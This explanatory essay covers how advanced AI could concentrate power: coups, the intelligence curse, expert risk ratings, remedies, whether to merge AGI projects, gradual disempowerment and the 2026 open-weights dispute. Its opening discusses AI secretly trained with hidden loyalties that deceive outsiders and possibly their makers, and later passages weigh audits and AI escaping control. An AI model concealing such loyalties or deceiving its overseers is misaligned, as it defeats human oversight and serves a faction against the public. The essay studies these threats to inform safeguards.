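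Filan added that an executive who knows an AI can hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that it's hiding something from him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some tests that it had never taught the AI to pass. He also argued that deliberately training an AI to deceive outsiders is much easier than the AI learning to deceive its makers unaided. But he conceded that a company planning a coup would have to push its AI into the army faster than its rivals did, and that an executive who feared the AI would hesitate to do so.

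The argument that a head of state could use AI to seize power is stronger than the argument that a company could. A president can take most of the steps openly and claim the right to do so, whereas an executive would have to deceive the army, the auditors and his own staff for years, using techniques that nobody has shown to work on that scale.

### Whether rivals would keep up

If many people had equally good AI, they could use it to expose and resist a plot to seize power. But Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow, both across the industry and within each company. Rising costs could force some developers out. The first to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the others, or a government might merge all the developers into one project. Inside a company, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, and executives could demand versions without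 safeguards for their own use.

So far, competition has kept the gaps between developers to months. Drago and Laine expect progress to be gradual enough for several powers to stay competitive. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that automated AI research might speed up progress only briefly, so that trailing developers catch up.

A lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. If AI could do a year's research in a month, a developer three months ahead would have the equivalent of a three-year lead. Developers may also withhold dangerous abilities from the public, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it restricted access to its Mythos model.

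Equal access to AI would do little against a president with loyal robots. Davidson told Filan that even if opponents had AI as good as the president's, they could not install it on robots that the government controls. Their AI could analyse and advise, but it would have no legal authority to act. Wider access to AI might therefore help people notice a coup, but their ability to stop it would depend on who commanded the robots.

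### Whether courts and armies would resist

80,000 Hours expects legislators, journalists and voters to try very hard to keep their power, provided they can tell what is happening. American soldiers are strongly attached to the Constitution, and Davidson noted that President Trump had run into friction with the military when he wanted its help deterring protests.

But soldiers and judges resist by refusing to do things. A judge's ruling has force only if someone carries it out, and a soldier replaced by a machine has no orders to refuse. Resistance would have to come early, while the government is deciding what the machines will obey, when the danger is easy to dismiss as speculation. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let the president go ahead.

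Filan asked why arms manufacturers had never overthrown a government, since they make enough weapons to do it. Davidson knew of no case where one had, and said this was because manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons and no single company makes them all. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but a government can still choose how many suppliers it uses.

Democracies can also fail without troops on the streets. Davidson pointed to Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power. He was most worried about countries such as China and Russia, where the leader starts with few checks to remove, and he admitted that their case sometimes felt hopeless. The report's remedies are designed for democracies.

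### Governments that no longer need workers' taxes

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they make money from them and risk losing power by neglecting them. A state that depends on taxes gains from good schools because educated workers earn more. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, schools would cost the state money and bring in little. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for them.

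They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that economists observe in many countries rich in oil or minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet almost three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. A government that gets its money from natural resources can neglect its people. In 2022, company taxes provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD's mostly rich member states, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether taxes on AI push other countries towards the levels of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

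Norway is also an obvious exception, because its oil has made its people rich. Oman is another. Between 1995 and 2014 it had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, a little over $8,000. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, whereas in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. One autocrat ruled each country for almost all of that time, so neither resource income nor the lack of democracy can explain the difference.

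Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and they cite research in which fairly democratic countries escaped the political damage that oil did elsewhere. In Oman, they say, the threat of revolt gave the ruler a reason to share the money. They doubt that such a threat would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, and a ruler who shares out of fear can stop once he is no longer afraid.

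For established democracies, this evidence is more encouraging than the word "curse" suggests, since institutions that were already strong seem to have held. But oil is an imperfect comparison. After Norway struck oil, most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and the country still needed them. If AI replaced most workers, people would keep the vote, but striking would gain them nothing. 80,000 Hours adds that elections might be too infrequent to have much effect during very fast change, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them.

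A government that has no financial reason to help its citizens does not necessarily have a reason to harm them. If AI made a country enormously rich, a small part of that wealth could keep everyone in comfort, and 80,000 Hours accepts that people without political power might still live well. However, they would depend on the generosity of whoever held that power.

The gradual and sudden routes could also reinforce each other. Great wealth makes it easier to buy political influence, and 80,000 Hours worries that people will come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. People with biased advisers might not notice how much power they had lost.

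Technology has both concentrated and spread power before. Drago and Laine cite a historical account in which scarce bronze could equip only a small class of warriors, who then dominated everyone else. Ironworking later made it possible to arm far more people, and power spread out again. Frontier AI currently looks more like bronze because it depends on vast data centres.

Drago and Laine's remedy is to "avert, diffuse, democratize". They would first protect society against AI-enabled catastrophes such as engineered diseases, so that safety was no longer a reason to put a few people in charge. They would then spread AI that makes workers more productive, give people AI systems under their own control, and make institutions more responsive to voters. The middle step is difficult because Drago and Laine also predict that AI will eventually do many jobs better without a person involved. A firm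 under competitive pressure would then have little use for AI that helps a person do the job.

### How experts rated the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

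For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable precautions. The four risks with the highest average severity had almost the same average.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
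|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 18.0% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. In a separate question open to all the experts, 23.5% put power centralisation among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. The experts expected precautions to help less with power centralisation than with competition, and one called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

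The 18% figure covers more than the chance of a coup. The category included any concentration of power and resources that led to an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who only expected a few companies to grow very rich at others' expense could rate it highly. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

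The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward. They note that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records. The confidence interval does not correct for any bias that most of the panel shared. The study is therefore better evidence of how specialists rank these dangers than of how likely the dangers are. The panel ranked the concentration of power about level with AI-assisted weapons.

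### The remedies

The many remedies Forethought proposes fall into two groups. Some give more people a share in using, building or governing advanced AI. Others leave the AI with the same people but limit what they can do with it.

| Remedy | How it would work | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing access | Staff, auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from all the main parties can use the most capable models, and the public can too where it's safe | Spreads use |
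| Several suppliers | The armed forces buy AI from independent developers, so a hidden loyalty in one company's systems cannot capture the whole force | Spreads building |
| Divided command | No one person directs enough military AI for a coup, and large operations need several officials' approval | Spreads governing |
| Divided decisions | Companies have strong independent boards, and contracts let both company and government veto dangerous projects | Spreads governing |
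| Rules on use | Developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties | Constrains |
| Audits | Independent experts search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | Constrains |
| Internal security | Companies log what their staff do and require several people to approve changes, including changes that executives want | Constrains |
| Disclosure | Developers report what their models can do and who is using them, and the law protects whistleblowers | Constrains |

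The constraints are useful but depend on someone enforcing them. An auditor can find a hidden loyalty, which is the sensing part of Chin and colleagues' conditions for control, but cannot intervene without help from a board, a regulator or a court. Rules are also hard to write. An AI trained to obey the law needs a way to decide what the law means when two authorities disagree. Forethought considers giving that decision to a committee, but points out that the committee could itself stage a coup if all the AI systems deferred to it completely.

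Sharing access brings back the objection about proliferation, and the report doesn't recommend publishing everything. It would generally share AI that is good at strategy with the public, give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, and keep weapons design under the supervision of several government bodies. In Forethought's view, leaving a dangerous ability with one person creates the greatest risk of a coup, and sharing it with a few trusted groups reduces that risk without giving the ability to terrorists. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the only choices are secrecy and open weights. However, someone would still have to decide whom to trust, and most of the public would have no access to the restricted abilities.

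Davidson went further when he spoke to Filan, saying that AI-enabled coups were a greater danger than AI-assisted bioterrorism. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of those will already control powerful AI. He added that he had not studied the comparison in depth.

A leader determined to seize power might simply cancel the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks many leaders would seize power only if an opportunity arose without their seeking it, so it helps to prevent such opportunities. Some safeguards are also hard for one person to remove. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and a legislature with access to the best AI will object to losing it.

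The remedies can also work against one another. More government oversight makes a coup by a company harder, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could make a coup by officials easier. Publicising the danger may give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to grab power before someone else does. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not to work on it directly.

Forethought also advises governments not to merge the leading developers into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. With one project, the army would have only one supplier, and no outsider would have AI good enough to check that supplier's work. But Forethought accepts that a single project could ease the race between developers and better protect model weights from theft.

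## Whether one project or several should build the most advanced AI

A government could end the rivalry between frontier developers by taking them over or merging them into one project. Either step could leave fewer people in charge of advanced AI, even though some of its proponents want to get AI out of the hands of a few.

### Proposals to nationalise or merge the developers

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the American government to seize the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so three days later he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), which suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

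Nationalisation would transfer the companies from shareholders to the public, but officials would run the laboratories, under a president who already commands the army. Ackerman worries that the companies are embedding themselves in the national security state. Public ownership could complete that process unless Congress or the courts were able to overrule the new managers.

Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together in a single project. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check that each country regulated its developers. Countries that refused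 could not import the most advanced chips.

The threat about chips is credible because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three suppliers in the world. By comparison, each item on the main list of nuclear export controls has between six and 59. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. He adds that the plan would make much less sense if better methods let people train frontier models with far less compute, or on computers spread across many sites.

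Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparisons common in this debate are leading AI policy astray. One difference is that the wartime project built something new in secret, whereas a merged AI project would have to take over businesses with around a billion users. Another is that a thief can copy an AI model but not uranium.

### Racing between companies and with China

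The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that the institute describes as rough. It examines what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several.

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety to protect its lead. Forethought expects this gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can also compete and a government can slow several companies through regulation. Competition also sometimes improves safety. Rivals look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

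The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the American project pooled all the country's chips, it might move faster and build a longer lead. That could make the world safer, because a country that is a year ahead can pause for six months to test a dangerous system and still be ahead.

But China could merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently. The American project could become bureaucratic and run short of new ideas. China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even if the United States had a longer lead, leaders who had created the project to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop and let China catch up.

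### Who would be able to check a single project

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to notice when one of them is doing something wrong, and a reason to say so. They also have to sell good AI cheaply and soon, or lose customers to a rival. A sole developer could keep its best systems for itself and give everyone else weaker ones.

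A single project would probably also be closer to the government. Every developer will have to deal with Washington, but a president can be much more involved with one project than with five. The project would gain the state's resources and lose some of its independence, and both changes make the kind of coup described in the last section easier.

Careful design could restore some of what the merger removed. The project might license its models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The law could forbid it to lobby, invest in the media or earn money beyond its purpose. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold. A company in a competitive market has to sell its product to survive, but a monopoly that sells access because of a policy can stop when the policy changes. Forethought had seen no plan explaining what would make a project with enormous power keep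 obeying its restrictions.

### Protection against theft

A single project would have fewer systems whose failure could expose its model weights, more money to spend on security, and the help of the intelligence agencies. The companies needed that help when Belfield wrote in 2024, because none of them met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A developer at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth level is meant to stop the most capable states.

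On the other hand, a single project would be a much more attractive target. Foreign governments would attack it sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready, and try harder. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a large enough project could be easier to break into than several small ones. The government could also protect separate companies, or require them to protect themselves.

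Forethought expects a merger of AI projects to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China. A criminal gang may give up if it can't get past better defences, but a rival state has the means to keep trying, and a stronger motive once all the best models are in one place.

### "Probably net bad"

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad". It expects centralising to concentrate power to an extreme degree. It expects the benefits to be modest, because China would respond and because governments could regulate and protect several companies. Forethought holds this view tentatively, but says readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good.

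The guess depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, at under 10%, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a serious risk of dictatorship in return for a slower, more careful project. The guess would also be wrong if governments could not regulate several companies, or if only a single project could keep its weights safe.

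Rising costs drive companies out of the market, so a merger may happen whatever anyone recommends. But Forethought points out that more than one company could survive. Suppose that building AGI costs a company $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion. Two companies could take $125 billion each and both make a profit. If one developer threatened to pull away from the rest, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, which would leave them only slightly behind.

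Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and some of its suggestions combine the two. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, and leave private companies to adapt and sell the models. Or several companies could keep building AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second option is probably the most useful compromise in the note, because it centralises one part of governing and leaves building spread out. The approving body would still need protection from capture, but it would not own the most powerful AI in the world.

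### How the number of holders changes the risk

Critics of spreading often appeal to simple arithmetic. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous AI has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that there are *N* holders. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In an invented example where each holder independently has a 1% chance (*p*) of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 1% with one holder, 4.9% with five and 63% with a hundred. A large enough group will probably include someone careless even if nearly everyone is careful.

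The formula assumes that one holder's disaster has no bearing on whether another has one, which is often false. If all hundred ran the same model and the only danger was a flaw in it, they might all be safe or all be in trouble, and the total risk would stay near 1%. The formula also keeps *p* fixed as holders are added, but racing could raise it and mutual scrutiny could lower it. If five developers watched one another closely, each one's risk might fall to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one disaster would be back at about 1%.

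The risk grows with time as well as with the number of holders. If the 1% is an annual risk, a sole holder who keeps the AI for a century also has a 63% chance of disaster.

The formula leaves out the danger that a sole holder will abuse the AI, which is the main fear of those who want control spread. To include it, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of someone using the AI to seize power is 10% with one holder, 2% with five, because they restrain one another, and zero with a hundred.

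| Holders | At least one disaster | Seizure of power | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 0% | 63% |

Five holders give the best result in this example, but other assumptions would make one holder or a hundred the best number. The two sides disagree about the inputs, so the arithmetic can't settle their dispute. It does show that a person can consistently oppose both a monopoly and universal access.

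### The unilateralist's curse

The risk can grow even if every holder is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates, with some random error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person is too optimistic about it.

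They give an example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

The same mathematics applies, with *p* now the chance that one person misjudges the action. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half. A sensible member of a group will therefore demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if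 their estimate is more than 1.

This applies to any developer considering releasing a powerful model while its competitors hold theirs back. Their decisions to hold back are some evidence that the developer is wrong to favor release. The evidence is weaker if they are holding back for commercial reasons, since the argument depends on everyone having the common good in mind.

Letting one person decide would remove the curse. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), considers a rule that only the tallest member of the group may act, and finds that it avoids most of the losses. But the rule leaves the group unprotected from that member's errors and biases, and a single AI project has the same problem. The 2013 paper instead favors deferring to laws and established institutions.

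The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If an allied AI project needed every government's consent to pause, a single government could prevent a pause when it was most needed.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people tend to cite the idea when they want to stop someone else from acting, and that acting without permission usually does more good than harm. The argument is a reasonable defence of independent research and journalism, where others can correct most mistakes, but it is less persuasive for a release that nobody can undo.

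### Whether stopping proliferation requires a monopoly

The most serious argument for concentrating power concerns AI that can invent new weapons. If an AI could design a plague that one person could make cheaply, and millions of people had that AI, somebody would eventually release one. Defences would help, but they would have to work against every weapon the AI could design and be in place before the first attack. Deterrence works between a few nuclear states because each knows whom to retaliate against and none wants to be destroyed, but it would not work against thousands of people with such weapons, some of them anonymous or suicidal. On this view, somebody has to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and they would need better AI than anyone else to do it.

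Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made a version of this argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He compared the spread of AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, though all would be better off if nobody did. The usual remedy is to play repeatedly, so that players can punish betrayal in the next round, but Herd thought there would be no next round. Whoever attacked first could hide, rapidly improve their AI and probably win, so even people who wanted peace would have a reason to strike before someone worse did.

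One reply is that defenders get better AI as well. Someone may use AI to make a virus in a basement, but others can use it to look for a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Large weapons such as nuclear missiles also need materials and sites that a government can watch. This reply is plausible for many threats, but one exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can rule one out.

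A better reply distinguishes enforcing a rule from owning the technology. Someone does need the power to prevent the worst uses of AI, but it needn't be the developer or a single person. Belfield's chip controls would let several governments stop an unauthorised training run while different companies built the systems. Legislatures could decide what the enforcers look for and courts could hear appeals, so control over enforcement would be spread more widely than control over development.

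The falling cost of training weakens plans that rely on inspection. As long as training a dangerous model requires a vast data centre, inspectors have only a few dozen sites to visit. If it eventually requires only a room full of ordinary computers, they would have to watch nearly everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would have a great deal of power whatever the law said. Spreading control over the most dangerous systems is therefore easier while they remain expensive to train.

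### Herd's case for a sole ruler

By 2026 Herd was arguing that rule by one person or a small group might turn out surprisingly well. In his scenario, the rulers control an obedient superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Herd argues that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. Rulers have caused so much suffering mainly because they were greedy, badly informed or afraid of losing power, which could mean torture or death for them and their families. Mao's and Khrushchev's officials, for example, told them what they wanted to hear about farming. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could get the truth by asking for it, and could make everyone on Earth rich at almost no cost to himself. Given centuries to reflect in complete safety, an ordinary person would probably become kinder. He puts the chance of a good outcome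 at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%.

His argument covers only AI that could take over the world or quickly invent new weapons, and he thinks that spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better. He also says that if there were no danger of AI escaping control, he would be undecided between concentrating it and letting it spread.

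Herd is right that no past ruler has had this kind of security, so history is an imperfect guide, but it is still relevant. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians tolerably and the Congolese atrociously during the same years. His character was the same in both places, but the Congolese had far less power to resist him. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need to take anything from anyone. That removes one motive for cruelty but leaves others, such as religion, ideology and the wish for admiration, and even a ruler who sincerely wanted to improve people could do them terrible harm.

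The claim that a superintelligence would advise a ruler honestly is also doubtful. Rulers usually choose advisers who agree with them, and the American government has already objected to restrictions on its use of Anthropic's AI. A ruler who disliked criticism could order the superintelligence to criticize less harshly. Herd thinks a ruler would find it hard to do this without noticing, but the ruler might not mind.

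Even if Herd's estimates are right, a risk of up to one in ten is very large when nobody could remove the ruler afterwards. Everyone else would still be subject to the ruler's will if things went well, and people object to such subjection in slavery even when the master is kind.

### If nobody can control it

Some campaigners think it makes little difference who owns a system that its owner can't control. ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts AI legislation and lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States. Its *About Us* argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so successfully building superintelligence would put humanity at risk of extinction. If that is true, neither a public nor a private owner should build it.

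The objection that developers could lose control of advanced AI is stronger than the claim that spreading it is dangerous, because a single merged project can lose control too. Having more projects is also more worrying if an AI acts on its own goals, since a developer's good intentions then don't make it safe and each extra project is another chance for the same accident.

Control over the developers still matters even if nobody can control the final product, because somebody has to decide to stop development. A company with shareholders and billions of dollars committed to data centres will find that hard. A legislature or regulator may find it easier, provided it can see what the company is training and shut it down. Wider governance of AI is therefore compatible with a ban and may be needed to get one.

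A ban would also have to cover every capable developer in every country, or the least cautious one would carry on alone. Enforcing it would require a lot of central authority, though less than a superintelligence would give its owner. People would still have to decide who controls the weaker systems that already exist, and those might be enough for a coup.

### How competition could disempower people

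Advocates of spreading control over advanced AI assume that if many independent groups hold it, they will keep one another in check. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence anyway, without a coup or a rogue AI, through what they call gradual disempowerment.

Suppose one of a hundred equal-sized firms replaces its managers with AI, cuts its costs and takes customers from the rest. The others can copy it, or keep their human managers and shrink. States face similar pressure if a neighbour automates its army or its economy. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but it makes the economy and the government less dependent on people. As with the intelligence curse, companies and states then have less reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice may also lose their influence. Adding more competitors would not slow this process and might speed it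 up.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss an obvious remedy, which is to give everyone an AI that represents their interests. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that this would help only a little, because companies and states also pursue goals of their own. He imagines that individuals now have 60% of the power to shape events, and companies and states 20% each. To extend the example, suppose that AI doubled what individuals could do but quadrupled what companies and states could do. The individuals' share would fall to 43%, even though everyone would be more capable than before.

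People wouldn't gain equally, either. A reader's comment on Kulveit's essay adds that the rich could afford more and faster AIs, and that reckless people would let theirs act with less supervision. People who started with an advantage and took the most risks would tend to pull ahead.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that disasters of this kind are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI really served them, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow problem gives people time to respond. The extra time is only partly reassuring, because a country that noticed the problem could still be afraid to act alone.

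*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI will keep improving while people gradually lose power. Frontier AI depends on working electricity grids, chip factories and customers with money to spend. If societies broke down as they lost control, they might no longer be able to build better AI.

Shareholders could also resist. They do not want to be ruled by the firms they own, and they can dismiss directors who hand too much control to AI. However, this protects people in proportion to their wealth, and many people own no shares. Laws that apply to every firm would protect them better. If every firm had to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, none would lose customers to a domestic rival by doing so. Only a treaty could do the same between countries. The gradual disempowerment argument is therefore a poor reason to merge the developers, though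 it does show why competition alone should not be relied on.

### A balance of power

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, rejects both a monopoly and the widest possible dispersal. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which gives his own views and not the company's, Ball (2026) considers the concentration of power the largest long-term danger from AI, for much the same reasons as Forethought.

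He takes his model from the founders of the United States, who feared concentrated power but did not try to spread it as widely as possible. They often described politics in terms borrowed from Newton's physics, with opposing forces holding institutions in their orbits. They wanted each institution to be strong enough to restrain the others but not strong enough to rule alone.

Applied to AI, this rules out both a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions and one in which a single company or a small group of companies controls the economy. Individuals should have broad control over the AI they use, even if that somewhat reduces security and growth. Governments should act together only against a small class of serious risks, and as narrowly as possible. When an AI's action could injure bystanders or damage their property, investigators should be able to trace that action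 to a responsible person or organisation, but people should be free to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

Ball admits that these principles conflict. A system that can trace a dangerous act to the person responsible could also expose a dissident, and a narrow list of serious risks may grow once an agency exists to enforce it. He also doesn't say how many developers there should be or who should be able to overrule them. As an employee of one of the largest developers, he has an interest in an answer that lets it survive, though that wouldn't make such an answer wrong.

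The analogy is hardest to apply to enforcement. The founders' institutions depended on people who could refuse orders, and Ball himself expects AI to weaken that restraint. He quotes James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" won't stop those who want power, but he hasn't yet proposed what would stop them once soldiers and officials are no longer needed.

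## The 2026 campaign to protect open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is nearly the opposite of concentrating AI in a single national project, because anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model. In July 2026 a large group of technology companies and a few non-profits asked the US government not to restrict the practice. They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI and make it safer. Anthropic disputed the safety claim, and other critics doubted that the companies were giving up any power.

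### How Kimi K3 led to the letter

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put the model within one generation of the leading American models. K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, and start-ups in America and Europe were already moving to Chinese models.

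Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had wanted to restrict such models for some time. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both ideas. By July 2026 some of them had left, and Kimi K3 revived the effort. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months the leading AI laboratories or their allies brought another idea for banning open models.

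The administration also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that the company had copied Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. He defended distillation as a normal way to make small, cheap models and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), that distinction could let Washington punish Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. But officials were also discussing broader measures, including a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

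### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta and the data company Palantir, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not signed. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

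A few signatories were non-profits: Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, and EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes its own models. Most of the others were businesses with a commercial interest. Nvidia's chips run both open and closed models, so it gains whenever more people use AI, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models that signed the letter too. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers on which many customers run open models.

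Companies that build products on AI want it to be cheap. One signatory, the food delivery company DoorDash, had to answer questions from two congressional committees that were investigating why American businesses adopt Chinese models. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, gave up very little by signing, because the letter's requests were directed only at policymakers and no signatory committed to publishing a model.

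Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. He was probably right about most of the participants, but the argument for open models predates the dispute. Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit, with researchers and campaigners among the signatories. They accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The 2026 signatories kept most of this reasoning and added an appeal to American leadership.

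### What Washington has decided since August

The government has not banned Chinese open models. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The letter probably helped, but officials had rejected similar bans a year earlier without such a letter. People in the industry also expected no harsh measures before a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September.

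In June, Trump signed an order calling for a system of testing advanced models before release. On 4 August officials showed companies the resulting document, which the White House has kept private. Developers may volunteer a model for a 30-day government review, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the system covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. This exemption is the campaigners' main victory. However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they might extend the system to open weights. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's 24-page technology strategy, published in August, never mentions open weights.

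Since then the government has acted mainly against China. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The chip restriction could reduce the supply of open weights more than a ban on using them would, because Chinese companies train most of the best open models and would find the next ones harder to build.

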